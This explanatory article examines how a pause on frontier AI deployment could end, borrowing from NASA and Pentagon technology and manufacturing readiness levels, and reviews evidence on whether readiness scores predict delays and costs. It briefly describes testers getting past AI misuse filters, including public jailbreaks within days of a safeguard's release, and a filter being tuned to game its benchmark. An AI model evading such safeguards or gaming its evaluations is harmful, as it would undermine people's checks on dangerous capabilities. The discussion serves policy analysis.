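# Readiness thresholds for ending a pause on frontier AI deployment

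## What a pause is and why its end needs a test

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build them. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts. This breadth makes it hard to list in advance everything a new model can do, including anything harmful.

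A pause, or moratorium, is a halt on some part of the work on such models that the people who impose it intend to end. It can be voluntary or ordered by a government. Because a pause, unlike a ban, is meant to end, someone has to decide what must be true before the work resumes. One answer is an exit criterion, a stated condition that someone must show to hold before the pause, or one stage of it, ends.

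### Training, internal use and release

A developer first trains a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, on very large computers until it performs well. Employees then use the model inside the company, and the developer may later release it to customers or the public. A pause can stop any of these stages while the others continue.

Deployment means putting a model into use, either inside the developer (internal deployment) or by releasing it to customers or the public (external deployment). People often say "deployment" when they mean only release, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal use, found that the word usually has the broader meaning. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, report that developers increasingly use highly capable models in-house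 to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. A pause on release alone would let that use continue. It would also leave the weights on the company's servers, where they might be stolen. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company may use a model only in-house for its entire lifetime, and a pause on release would not affect such a model.

In November 2026 Anthropic had all three kinds of halt in place. It had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). It had also paused the general release of new frontier models and restricted employees' use of one model, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Saying that a company has "paused" therefore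 doesn't make clear which activity it has stopped.

Release is the stage that matters most here because it exposes people outside the company to a risk they had no say in, and because it is hard to undo. A company can cut off access to a model it hosts, though some harm may already have happened, and it cannot recall weights it has published. Release is also easy to observe, since outsiders can see whether a model is on sale but mostly have to take a developer's word about what it is training.

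### A date, a decision or a condition

Suppose a company has trained a model that can write working attacks on the software that controls water utilities. A filter is meant to block requests for such attacks, but hired testers get past it in 30 of 100 attempts, so the company holds the model back. When may it release the model?

A pause could end on a fixed date, say 1 March, so that nobody can dispute when it is over. But the date doesn't depend on whether the filter works. If engineers fix the filter in January, customers with harmless uses for the model still have to wait until March. If the filter still fails 30 times in 100 on 1 March, the model is released anyway, unless somebody extends the pause, in which case the date has only fixed the day on which a person decides. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of how a treaty restricting AI development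 might end, rates a fixed time limit high on verifiability and low on accuracy, where accuracy means capturing whether the risks have fallen. Finke adds that developers who expect the limit to lapse can use the wait to prepare for a burst of work, and that a known end date gives interested parties a specific time to press their case.

The company could instead let its chief executive lift the pause when satisfied. This would allow the executive to take account of things that nobody foresaw, such as a new style of attack that appeared in February. But suppose that a rival launches a similar model that same month and the company's sales fall. A week later, the executive declares the filter good enough at 12 failures in 100. No outsider can tell whether 12 would have been good enough in January, and the executive may not know either. Discretion can also lead to too much delay, because an official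 who would be blamed for an accident but not for a late release may never be satisfied.

Even a pause that seems to have an end date can depend on someone's discretion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company could prolong its training delay past January "if we are not satisfied" with progress on safety and security (quoted in Johnson). Amodei has also proposed that governments should be able to block releases, under a defined administrative process that would prevent arbitrary and secretive judgement calls. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the power but doubts that any process can eliminate contested judgement calls given the current science of risk assessment. That doubt seems right, because officials who must give reasons for their decisions would still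 have to judge risks that nobody knows how to measure.

The company's remaining option is to commit to releasing the model once the filter stops at least 99 of 100 attacks in an agreed test. This gives the engineers a target and outsiders something to check. It also makes the end of the pause depend on the problem that caused it.

Plenty can still go wrong, mostly with the number. The engineers might tune the filter on those same 100 attacks until it stops them all but still misses new ones. That is gaming, which means improving a score without improving what the score should measure. The 100 attacks might all be in English. The company might have picked 99 because its engineers could reach it, without asking what one failure in 100 would mean in use. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least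 once. The number might also be out of reach for any filter, which would make the pause a ban in practice.

Finke expects companies with money at stake to put substantial effort into satisfying a condition, whatever its purpose, and thinks opponents of AI development might work to keep it unsatisfied even after development had become safe. Finke also finds that accurate conditions are generally harder to verify, because progress in safety research is hard to establish without ambiguity. The water-utility test has the same problem, since a count of blocked attacks is easy to check but only loosely related to whether the public is safe. People can improve how a condition is written and measured, but a fixed end date such as 1 March would give no information about the filter however carefully it was drafted.

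### Two public calls for a pause

The two best-known appeals to halt AI development both came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. Both are vague about how the halt would end.

The first is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for "at least 6 months". During that time, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Six months was only a minimum, so the letter set no end date. It also didn't link the end of the pause to the protocols. It left unclear whether training should resume in month seven if the protocols were unfinished, and who would judge whether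 systems met the safety standard. The letter did ask for the pause to be "public and verifiable", but that requirement concerned whether laboratories had stopped, not when they could resume.

Besides the protocols, the letter listed new regulators, liability rules and a system of audits and certification. Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's staff conceded that this wider programme would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". They also said that the call did not cover systems already on the market, so existing products would have stayed on sale even with full compliance.

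No major AI company heeded the letter (O'Brien, 2025, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*), so nobody had to settle how the pause would end. When the six months ran out in September 2023, the Future of Life Institute issued a press release, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), which pointed to hearings in the US Congress and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law.

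The second appeal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025, set conditions instead of a fixed period. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the project has "strong public buy-in". Each condition addresses a real worry about the technology. According to O'Brien, one signatory, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, denied that the statement was a moratorium in the usual sense and described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. On that reading, the policy consists entirely of its exit condition, and its effect depends on what counts as "adequate".

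Yet it is hard to say what would meet either condition. It is unclear whose consensus would count and how broad it would have to be. Finke suggests surveying AI experts in the United States and China about the risks and the most promising remedies, but expects that such a survey would now produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority. Public buy-in looks easier to measure, since pollsters routinely measure opinion. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that in a poll the Institute released alongside the statement, 64% of Americans held that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. But the statement gives no figure at which support would become "strong", and it does not limit "public" to Americans. The definition of superintelligence also varies slightly.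 Hardin defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, while the statement's preamble sets the bar at "essentially all" of them.

Neither text names a body that would declare the pause over or describes the evidence that body would need. Neither covers the release of a model that already exists. This is partly because an appeal that needs thousands of signatures has to be too short for a technical annex. Later appeals have gone further. A joint statement by civil society groups in September 2026, reproduced in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), covers deployment and sale as well as development, and lists five conditions, including independent certification before release.

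### Readiness levels as a model

Engineers have faced a similar problem for decades. A space agency that wants to put a new kind of engine on a spacecraft has to decide whether the engine is ready, and the people who built it are seldom the best judges. NASA developed the technology readiness level (TRL) scale for such decisions, and the US Department of Defense and many others adopted it. The scale has nine steps, from basic principles to successful operation. Reviewers gather evidence on each critical technology, meaning one that the system depends on and that is new or used in a new way, and assign it a level. The project can pass a decision point, called a gate, only if these technologies have reached the level set beforehand or someone with authority grants a waiver. This approach is attractive for ending an AI pause because the levels are defined before the results come in, an engineer's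 confidence does not count as a demonstration, and people outside the project can understand the outcome.

A scale of technical maturity measures whether something works, so a model can score higher as it becomes more dangerous. The water-utility model would sit near the top of the scale because employees use it every day and its attack code runs, but that competence is the reason for holding it back.

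Applying the scale to the filter instead of the model helps somewhat, because a safeguard can be immature in the ordinary engineering sense. But attackers study a filter and adapt to it, whereas the heat of re-entry does not change in response to the design of a heat shield. Finke describes a test in which well-paid testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a safeguarded system, and none of them got harmful output from it on every test case. A reviewer who had seen only that result could reasonably have called the safeguard proven, but when the developers opened the system to the public, several people got harmful output on every test case within five days.

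Even a long record of good performance by a filter would not fully settle whether to release the model. The harm from attacks that get through depends on conditions outside the laboratory, such as whether the utilities have repaired their software. Deciding how much harm is acceptable in return for the model's benefits also takes a judgement that no engineering scale can provide. An exit test could borrow mainly the procedure of readiness levels, and the content of each level would have to be new.

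### The case against pausing

Some people reject the exercise because they think nobody should pause at all. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that the benefits are too large to put off, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that developers can build it safely if they take enough care. Amodei objects to halting development as a whole but favours slowing it down, and Anthropic has its own pause on releases.

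The worry about rivals is widely shared, even among people who want the option to slow down. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools for pacing AI development internationally, and observed that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The Future of Life Institute argued in 2023 that six months is too little time for anyone to catch up, but that depends on the size of the lead. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a training halt much longer than the six months proposed in 2023 would use up the whole lead if China kept going. Lifland, who wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, agrees that the American lead is far shorter than the many years of slowdown that safety would require, and concludes that a deal with China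 is probably necessary.

This objection applies less to a pause on release alone, because the developer can keep training and using its models while it waits. But the developer loses revenue, and the public cannot use the product.

A clear exit test answers part of the case. If the test tracks the danger that justified the pause, the pause lasts only as long as that danger, which limits the lost benefits. A test also makes a pause easier to agree on, because a company or government will more readily stop if it can see what would let it start again. Finke notes that some people regard the lack of consensus on how an agreement would end as a barrier to having one. A shared test would also let competitors wait for the same condition instead of guessing when the others will resume deployment.

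A criterion for ending a pause does not help with a rival who accepts none. For that case, Lifland proposes a separate rule that if negotiations fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race, the United States should resume development as slowly as it can without losing its lead. Under that rule, a pause could end without any progress on safety.

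## How technology and manufacturing readiness are scored

A readiness level is a whole number that records how far a technology has been demonstrated and how closely the test conditions resembled real use. It does not measure quality, so a mediocre battery that has flown on ten spacecraft has a higher level than an excellent one that has worked only on a laboratory bench. Mission planners know from the first battery's flights what to expect of it.

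### From seven levels to an international standard

Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, devised the first technology readiness scale in 1974. Its seven levels were not formally defined until 1989, according to NASA's article *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. The US National Academies' appendix *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels* dates the scale to the 1980s, probably because the written definitions came then. *The NASA technology push towards future space mission systems*, a conference paper by Sadin, Povinelli and Rosen (1988), discusses the level a technology must reach before researchers can transfer it effectively to its users, so the scale's early purpose was to judge when to make that transfer.

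NASA moved to nine levels during the 1990s. The white paper *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) gave a definition, an example and a rough indication of cost for each level. By then NASA had used the approach "on-and-off" for many years and had recently added it to its management instructions.

The scale spread to weapons buying with the help of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. In 1999 GAO concluded that putting immature technology into a product raised the risk of delays and cost overruns, and it recommended wider use of the levels. The Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023) records that the department formally endorsed the levels in 2001, produced a handbook on assessments in 2003 and revised its guidance in 2005, 2009 and 2011. Many of the guidebook's recommendations come from GAO's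 *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), a manual for any federal agency, written with help from more than 180 experts.

ESA's *TRL Handbook* (2008) gave assessors at the European Space Agency questions to ask and evidence to look for. The European Union adopted the scale in Horizon 2020, the research funding programme it began in 2014. ISO's *Space systems* (2013), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization dated 1 November 2013, draws on the versions used by NASA, the Department of Defense and European space agencies. Europe's space standards body adopted the text with minimal changes, as described in its handbook (ECSS, 2017). ISO confirmed the standard in a review that ended in February 2026.

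ISO intended its definitions mainly for space hardware but said they could be used more widely. US agencies had already applied the levels well beyond space hardware. The Department of Energy applies them to plants that treat radioactive waste, and the Department of Transportation applies them to highway research.

### The nine levels

The table follows the Department of Defense's version for hardware, with the evidence GAO lists for each level. A breadboard is a rough assembly built to test whether the parts work together, not to look like the finished product.

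| Level | What people have shown | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | Published research |
| 2 | A possible application | Analysis on paper |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function | Laboratory measurements compared with predictions |
| 4 | Parts working together in a laboratory | Breadboard tests, with an estimate of how they differ from the final system |
| 5 | Parts working together in a relevant environment | Breadboard tests with realistic supporting equipment in simulated conditions |
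| 6 | A prototype working in a relevant environment | Tests of a prototype near its final performance, weight and volume |
| 7 | A prototype working in the operational environment | Tests in the real conditions of use |
| 8 | The finished system, qualified by test | Tests of the final configuration across the expected range of conditions |
| 9 | The finished system in successful use | Reports from real operations |

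The early levels take an idea from basic research to laboratory testing. Mankins's example of level 1 is a study of how a new fibre's strength changes with temperature. At level 2, someone proposes a use for such a finding but has not yet tested it by experiment. Level 3 requires both analysis and laboratory work. A propulsion concept that depends on slushy, super-cooled hydrogen might reach it when a laboratory first produces hydrogen at the right temperature and pressure. At level 4, the separate pieces must work together, though engineers may improvise the assembly and use artificial inputs.

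Levels 5 to 7 matter most for decisions because gates are usually set at 6 or 7. At these levels, the score depends heavily on the test environment. GAO defines a relevant environment as one that simulates the most important and most stressing aspects of real operation. ISO defines it as the minimum subset of the operational environment needed to demonstrate the critical functions. Both definitions allow testers to omit some operating conditions, so somebody has to decide which conditions could make the technology fail. GAO advises deciding this separately for each critical technology.

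Mankins's example for level 5 is a new solar-cell material. Engineers build it into an actual array, connect the array to power supplies and a supporting structure, and test it in a vacuum chamber under simulated sunlight. The array is not weightless in the chamber, but weight has little effect on whether a solar cell produces current.

Level 6 requires a prototype or model that represents the intended system much better than a breadboard does. If only space can provide the relevant environment, engineers also have to test it there. Mankins gives the example of a radiator that sheds heat through liquid droplets. Whether it works depends on the combination of weightlessness, vacuum and temperature, so a small-scale model has to fly in space before the technology can reach level 6. Mankins estimates that level 6 costs a fraction of what level 7 does if ground tests are enough, and nearly as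 much if they are not. A project therefore has a financial reason to argue that a chamber on the ground counts as a relevant environment.

Level 7 requires demonstrating a prototype that matches or nearly matches the planned system in the environment where people will use it. The National Academies' *Criteria for Technology Readiness Levels* gives the example of a prototype on a testbed aircraft. Mankins counts the Mars Pathfinder rover as a level 7 demonstration for later small rovers based on its design. NASA did not always carry out this step. Mankins reserves it for technologies that are critical to a mission and relatively risky, and says its purpose is more to give managers confidence than to advance research.

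Agencies define readiness levels differently, so a claim of "level 6" is hard to interpret without the definition behind it. In GAO's collection of official scales, the Department of Energy's level 7 requires a full-scale prototype in a *relevant* environment, while the Department of Defense's requires an *operational* environment. The Department of Energy distinguishes levels 5, 6 and 7 mainly by scale, from laboratory to full size, and lets a plant use substitutes for radioactive waste at level 7. The Department of Transportation's level 5 requires only a fully controlled laboratory setting, which other agencies would normally rate level 4. In NASA's 2013 table, the heading for level 6 specifies an operational environment, but the description beside it specifies a relevant one.

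In the software version of the scale, the Department of Defense expects experiments with realistic problems at level 5, full-scale realistic problems and partial integration with existing systems at level 6, and a prototype well integrated with operational systems at level 7. GAO adds that an information technology's environment includes its data and security conditions, such as the nature of the adversary and the methods of attack.

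That addition matters a lot for the misuse filter on the water-utility model. A test with 100 prepared attacks would probably support level 4, because the testers control everything. Levels 5 and 6 would require testers with the skill, time and tools of the people the filter has to stop. Level 7 would require actual users and attackers, which means releasing the model to somebody, so no developer could satisfy a rule requiring level 7 before any release.

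At level 8 the system is in its final form and has passed its tests, which usually ends development. Level 9 requires success in actual missions. For a spacecraft, Mankins includes the small fixes engineers make in roughly the first 30 days after launch.

The levels are ordered but not evenly spaced, so averaging them makes no sense. Going from 6 to 7 may take far more work than going from 3 to 4, and ISO notes that a level does not indicate the effort needed to reach the next one. When a programme groups several critical technologies, GAO gives the group the level of its least mature member, so that an unproven technology is not overlooked because the others are proven.

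A level can also fall. ISO allows assessors to downgrade an item if a project reuses it in a more demanding system, if its electronics become obsolete or if the people who knew how to make it have left. GAO reports that experts consider a rating valid for one to six months, depending on how quickly the technology changes. Improvements also need new scores. NASA would put a major improvement to a fuel cell back at level 1 while the original stayed at 9. Mankins restarts an upgrade "at the appropriate level", a more flexible rule that seems better suited to products that change often. A developer that retrained its misuse filter every month would need a rule like this, because the old filter's record would only partly apply to the new one.

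### The five steps of an assessment

A readiness assessment is the formal review that assigns the levels. GAO distinguishes an assessment for the governing body that decides whether a programme may pass a gate from a less formal one that engineers use to track their own progress. The full procedure has five steps.

The programme manager or developer drafts a plan for the assessment that states its purpose, budget, definitions and how to handle disagreement. The plan should also set in advance how many tests are enough and what would count as success. GAO generally recommends a team of three to five specialists with experience of judging maturity. For a gate decision, they should come from outside the programme and sign statements of independence. However, the programme manager often recruits them, so the manager has some influence over who judges the work. Where a field is too small to supply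 independent experts, GAO suggests that a separate review board check the team's approach and findings.

**Choice of critical technologies.** GAO offers two lists of questions for finding the new or newly used technologies on which a system depends. The technical questions include whether engineers have modified the technology or will run it in an unfamiliar environment. The programmatic questions include whether gaps in understanding could significantly affect cost, schedule or performance. A technology is a candidate if at least one answer on each list is "yes". To avoid overlooking anything, the team usually works from a breakdown of the whole system into its parts, and it records its reasons for including or excluding each technology.

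Familiarity is a common reason for leaving a critical technology off the list. The US Army began developing an artillery system called Crusader in 1994 and failed to identify all of the system's critical technologies. The Department of Defense later attributed this failure partly to the Army's long experience with some of them. An omission can do more damage than a generous score, because an omitted technology gets no score. A list that is too long draws money and attention away from the parts that need the most work.

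ISO warns readers not to confuse technology-critical functions with safety-critical ones. An old, well-proven emergency valve may be vital to safety and still need no readiness score. Anyone who adapts the procedure to a pause on AI would also have to list anything whose failure could cause serious harm, however familiar it is.

The team first agrees with the programme manager on what evidence each level requires. It then reads the test reports, interviews the people who ran the tests and checks that the test item and environment were suitable. Performance is adequate if the item did what it had to do, and evidence is sufficient if it did so often enough to be statistically significant. The team may assign a level, ask for more information or conclude that the tests do not support any rating. Some agencies use calculators that turn answers to standard questions into a level. Supporters value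 the consistency, but critics worry that assessors will answer the questions without thinking them through.

The team leader writes a report citing the exact documents behind each rating, down to the chapter or page. Managers check the facts and respond in writing. If they disagree with a rating, they must support their objection with evidence, and it goes to the decision-makers alongside the original rating.

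Decision-makers compare the levels in the report with the level required at their gate. US law requires the critical technologies in major weapons programmes to reach level 6 before full development, but allows waivers. GAO recommends level 7, but accepts 6 where testing in the operational environment would be impractical, as in space. If a technology falls short, the programme can switch to a mature alternative, relax its requirements or draw up a maturation plan, which sets out the tests, money and time needed to reach the target. The US Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft programme entered development in 2004 with none of its four critical technologies mature, but it had identified a mature backup for each. GAO calls it unacceptable to find that a technology is immature and then carry on as if it will mature on schedule by itself.

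GAO describes the assessment as a review, not a pass/fail exercise. It does not measure risk or determine whether a project proceeds, though a governing body may refuse to let a project proceed because of a low level. A test for ending an AI deployment pause could divide the work the same way, with one group reporting what the evidence supports and another deciding whether that is enough.

### One component from claim to score

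Suppose a company is building a spacecraft with a droplet radiator of the kind Mankins describes. A generator sprays hot oil droplets across a gap, the droplets cool as they fly, and a collector catches them for reuse. The next gate requires level 6, and the project manager claims the radiator has reached it.

The company brings in four outside specialists, who cover fluid flow, heat transfer, materials and spacecraft testing. Before they look at any results, they agree with the manager to use Mankins's levels and GAO's definition of a relevant environment. They also agree that the relevant environment for this radiator must combine weightlessness, vacuum and realistic temperatures. The radiator is a critical technology because the company has never flown one and the spacecraft would overheat without it.

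The manager offers three pieces of evidence:

- Calculations and bench tests show that the generator and collector work together.
- A breadboard version flew in a small vacuum tank aboard an aircraft, which followed 40 arcs with about 20 seconds of weightlessness in each. The collector caught the droplets as predicted, but the oil was at room temperature.
- A half-scale prototype ran with hot oil for 300 hours in a large vacuum chamber on the ground. It shed 4.8 kilowatts of heat, close to the predicted 5.0.

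The manager's case rests on the chamber test. The prototype was realistic, its size was acceptable because engineers can scale the design up, and the result matched the prediction.

The specialists then interview the test engineers and learn that the generator stood above the collector, so gravity carried the droplets down into it. In orbit, a droplet that left at a slight angle would drift away, so the chamber test left out weightlessness, the condition most likely to make the design fail. The aircraft flights did include weightlessness, but only for about 13 minutes in total, and they used a rough assembly and cold oil, which is thicker and may form droplets differently. No test combined all three conditions, and the prototype has never operated in weightlessness.

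A team could assign level 5 because the breadboard worked in partly realistic conditions and the chamber test adds evidence about heat. A stricter team might argue for level 4 under ISO's wording, because no single test included everything the critical function depends on.

The manager objects in writing that a flight test would cost nearly as much as a level 7 demonstration, and that a computer simulation already predicts success in orbit. The cost may justify choosing another radiator, but it doesn't show that this one works. The simulation deserves more weight, since GAO accepts calibrated models as a supplement to tests. But nobody has checked this model against hot oil in weightlessness, which is the case in dispute. The rating therefore stays at 5, and the objection goes into the report.

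The company's board can now choose whether to pay to fly the half-scale model outside a space station, fit a heavier conventional radiator, or waive the requirement and openly accept the risk. If it chooses the flight, the maturation plan should set a deadline for switching to the conventional radiator if the droplets still escape.

### The ten manufacturing levels

Manufacturing readiness levels (MRLs) assess whether a working technology can be made in quantity. A radiator that works in orbit, for example, may still be impossible to mass-produce. The Department of Defense's scale has ten levels, which GAO summarizes.

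| Level | What the manufacturer can do | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify basic manufacturing problems | Studies |
| 2 | Identify ways to make the product | Paper studies and analysis |
| 3 | Show that a manufacturing concept works | Analysis or laboratory experiments |
| 4 | Make the technology | Laboratory |
| 5 | Make prototype components | Production-relevant |
| 6 | Make a prototype system or subsystem | Production-relevant |
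| 7 | Make systems, subsystems or components | Production-representative |
| 8 | Begin production at a low rate | Pilot line |
| 9 | Begin production at the full rate | Low-rate production |
| 10 | Sustain full-rate production and keep improving it | Full-rate production |

The settings in the manufacturing scale serve the same purpose as the test environments in the technology scale. A production-relevant setting has some features of the eventual factory, such as its tools or ordinary production workers. A production-representative setting is closer to the factory, and a pilot line is a small working version of it.

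The two scales are linked because a factory cannot settle its methods while engineers are still changing the product. MRL 4 requires at least TRL 4, and MRL 6 requires at least TRL 6. At MRL 8, when low-rate production begins, the technology should have reached TRL 7 or 8. MRL 10 requires TRL 9. Like TRLs, MRLs show only the order of the stages.

Each level sets requirements in several areas, mainly design, materials, control of the manufacturing process, quality, cost, workforce, tools and facilities, suppliers and the wider industrial base. A company with an excellent design could therefore still sit at a low level because only one supplier can make a certain alloy. The requirements in each area tighten as the levels rise. For the workforce, a manufacturer at MRL 4 has identified the skills it will need. Its workers have demonstrated those skills on prototypes by MRL 6 and on the pilot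 line by MRL 8. For cost, the manufacturer first identifies what will make the product expensive, then replaces estimates with pilot-line results at MRL 8, and has met its targets for low-rate production by MRL 9.

A working prototype does not show that a technology can be produced reliably. Skilled engineers may have built it by hand, picked the best of twenty parts and adjusted the rest until everything fitted. ISO's definition of mature technology requires reproducible processes for design, manufacture, test and operation. An item that meets every requirement "by chance" does not qualify if its makers are unlikely to be able to produce another on a reliable schedule.

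A developer can copy a finished software filter exactly but will also update or retrain it, and each new version may behave differently. For software, the manufacturing question is therefore whether the developer's process reliably produces good filters, which one successful version cannot establish.

### Measuring whether a process can repeat itself

Manufacturers often express repeatability with the process capability index, Cpk. It compares the room between the average item and the nearer permitted limit with the natural spread of the process:

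Cpk = min(upper limit − mean, mean − lower limit) / (3 × standard deviation)

The standard deviation measures how widely items vary around their average. Suppose the radiator's pump needs a shaft between 9.94 and 10.06 millimetres across. The factory's shafts average 10.02 millimetres, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The average is 0.04 from the upper limit and 0.08 from the lower limit. Dividing the smaller distance by 3 × 0.01 gives a Cpk of 1.33, a common industrial target.

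At 1.33, the nearer limit lies four standard deviations from the mean. If the sizes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about 32 shafts per million will fall outside that limit, and a negligible number will fall outside the farther one.

Small shifts in the average can greatly change the failure rate. If the average drifts by another hundredth of a millimetre, to 10.03, Cpk falls to 1.0 and about 1,350 shafts per million exceed the upper limit. If the factory centres the process at 10.00, Cpk rises to 2.0 and failures fall to about two per billion. The chance of a failure also grows with complexity, so a machine with 1,000 independent dimensions, each with a Cpk of 1.33, would have at least one out of limits about 3% of the time.

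The same arithmetic shows that a single prototype proves little. If the standard deviation were 0.04 instead of 0.01, with the average still at 10.02, Cpk would be only 0.33 and about 18% of shafts would be unusable, but the first shaft off the machine would still have an 82% chance of passing inspection. One shaft also gives no information about spread, so it isn't enough to calculate Cpk.

The failure rates hold only if the process is stable and its output follows a normal distribution. In practice, tools wear, suppliers change their materials, and extreme items can be more common than a normal distribution predicts. A misuse filter fits these assumptions even less well because attackers adapt to it.

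Even for shafts, a measured Cpk is an estimate. By a standard approximation, a result of 1.33 from 30 shafts is compatible with a true value from about 1.0 to 1.7. The failure rate would be more than 1,000 shafts per million at the bottom of that range and fewer than one per million at the top. With 300 shafts, the range narrows to roughly 1.2 to 1.4. Manufacturers need a run of that size to learn how their process behaves, and a pilot line lets them make one before committing to full production.

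## Whether readiness scores predict how a project turns out

Agencies set a minimum readiness level at a gate because they expect mature technology to cause fewer problems later. Researchers usually test this by comparing a project's readiness level at the start of development with how far it ran past its budget or schedule. Projects that start with low levels tend to finish later. The evidence on cost is weaker, and no study has cleanly separated the effect of the technology from the effect of good management.

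### The 1999 study behind GAO's advice

GAO's case for strict gates rests largely on its 1999 study *Best Practices*, which covered 23 technologies. Four came from Ford and the satellite maker Hughes, and 19 from five weapon programmes. GAO asked the managers of each technology what readiness level it had reached when engineers first included it in a product. The answers ranged from 2 to 9.

GAO could give cost and schedule results for only four products, which between them used 13 of the technologies.

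| Product | Levels of its new technologies at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 5, 5, 3, 3, 3 | 101% | 120% |
| BAT anti-tank munition | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford's Jaguar car | 8, 8 | None | None |

The two products with mature technology stayed on budget and on time. But with only four products, chance alone would produce that split one time in six. The scores also failed to rank the two that overran, since Comanche started with higher levels than BAT and did worse. GAO cautions that the Army also changed Comanche's scope, funding and pace, and that immature technology was only one cause of its problems. A voice control for a car is also easier to develop than an attack helicopter, whatever their readiness levels.

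The managers scored readiness after they knew how their projects had turned out. A manager whose helicopter project took more than twice as long as planned may prefer to blame immature electronics rather than poor planning. GAO had also picked the commercial firms because they were known for developing advanced products quickly, so the sample was unlikely to include a mature technology that failed.

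Comparing the parts of Comanche with each other is more convincing, because the same Army programme managed them all. The engine and rotor started at level 5 and added little to the overruns. The integrated avionics and the infrared night sensor started at level 3, and about ten years later neither had passed level 5.

The measured delay also depends on the date from which it is counted. Ford had worked on voice control for more than ten years before it tied the technology to a particular car, and none of that time counts as delay. The US Navy tested a new kind of periscope at sea in 1992 and 1993, before requiring it for the Virginia class submarine in 1995. A gate may therefore move the waiting to an earlier stage without shortening it. That can still be worth doing, because a small laboratory team costs much less to keep waiting than a full engineering workforce. Industry experts told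 GAO that solving a problem before product development saves about ten times as much as solving it afterwards.

GAO's 2020 guide reprints the same four products, so its comparison of mature and immature technologies adds no new data. It does add the case of Future Combat Systems, a US Army plan for 14 weapon systems and a shared information network. Halfway through its development schedule, after five years and $12 billion, 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature. The programme ended in 2011, though GAO blames its cost, acquisition strategy and weak oversight as well as the immature technologies.

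### Delays in spacecraft

Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007) studied a larger sample of 28 NASA programmes in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*. They divided each programme's delay by the length of its original schedule, so a four-year project that took six years slipped by 50%. They fitted curves to the average and the worst slippage at each starting level. The last column below comes from their curve for the worst cases.

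| Level at the start | Average slippage | Worst slippage, from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 209% |
| 5 | 57% | 118% |
| 6 | 20% | 67% |
| 7 | 19% | 38% |
| 8 | 7% | 21% |

The curve for the average is:

average slippage = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × level)

Each extra level therefore cuts the expected slippage by about 43%. The curve fits well, with an R² of 0.94 (1 is a perfect fit), but it fits five averages, and averaging removes most of the differences between individual programmes. At every level, including 4, at least one programme finished almost exactly on schedule. This surprised Dubos and colleagues, who suspected that those programmes had built spare time into their plans. If so, slippage depends on how optimistic the original schedule was as well as how mature the technology was.

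The paper also uses the curve to recommend that a programme starting at level 6 add 43% to its schedule to keep its chance of finishing late to 20% or less. This figure assumes that delays follow a bell curve, which Dubos and colleagues admit they had too little data to check. It also uses the curve's average slippage for level 6, which is 29%, although the actual programmes at that level averaged 20%. With about six programmes at each level, the general trend is more believable than any particular margin. In *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (2011), Conrow re-examined the paper's claims about schedule risk and how to model it, and later co-wrote a study of weapon programmes that reached a more limited conclusion.

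### Costs in weapon programmes

That study began with a preliminary analysis, *Empirical Assessment Of Technology and Design Parameters on the Schedule and Cost* (Katz, Sarkani and Mazzuchi, 2012). It started from GAO's reports on 128 weapon programmes, dropped ships and programmes with too little data, and drew 32 of the remaining 54 at random. It then grouped the programmes by maturity and fitted the same type of curve. For the period up to the design review, R² was 0.988 for delay and 0.991 for growth in unit cost.

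The earlier result for cost, which had an R² of 0.99 on grouped data, did not hold up in a fuller analysis. Katz, Sarkani and colleagues (2015), in *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost*, found that meeting GAO's standard for mature technology affected only a programme's schedule. *Application of System Maturity Level to Cost and Schedule Risk in Major DoD Programs*, a dissertation that proposes a different measure, found no earlier research showing a statistically significant link between a system's overall technology maturity and its cost growth.

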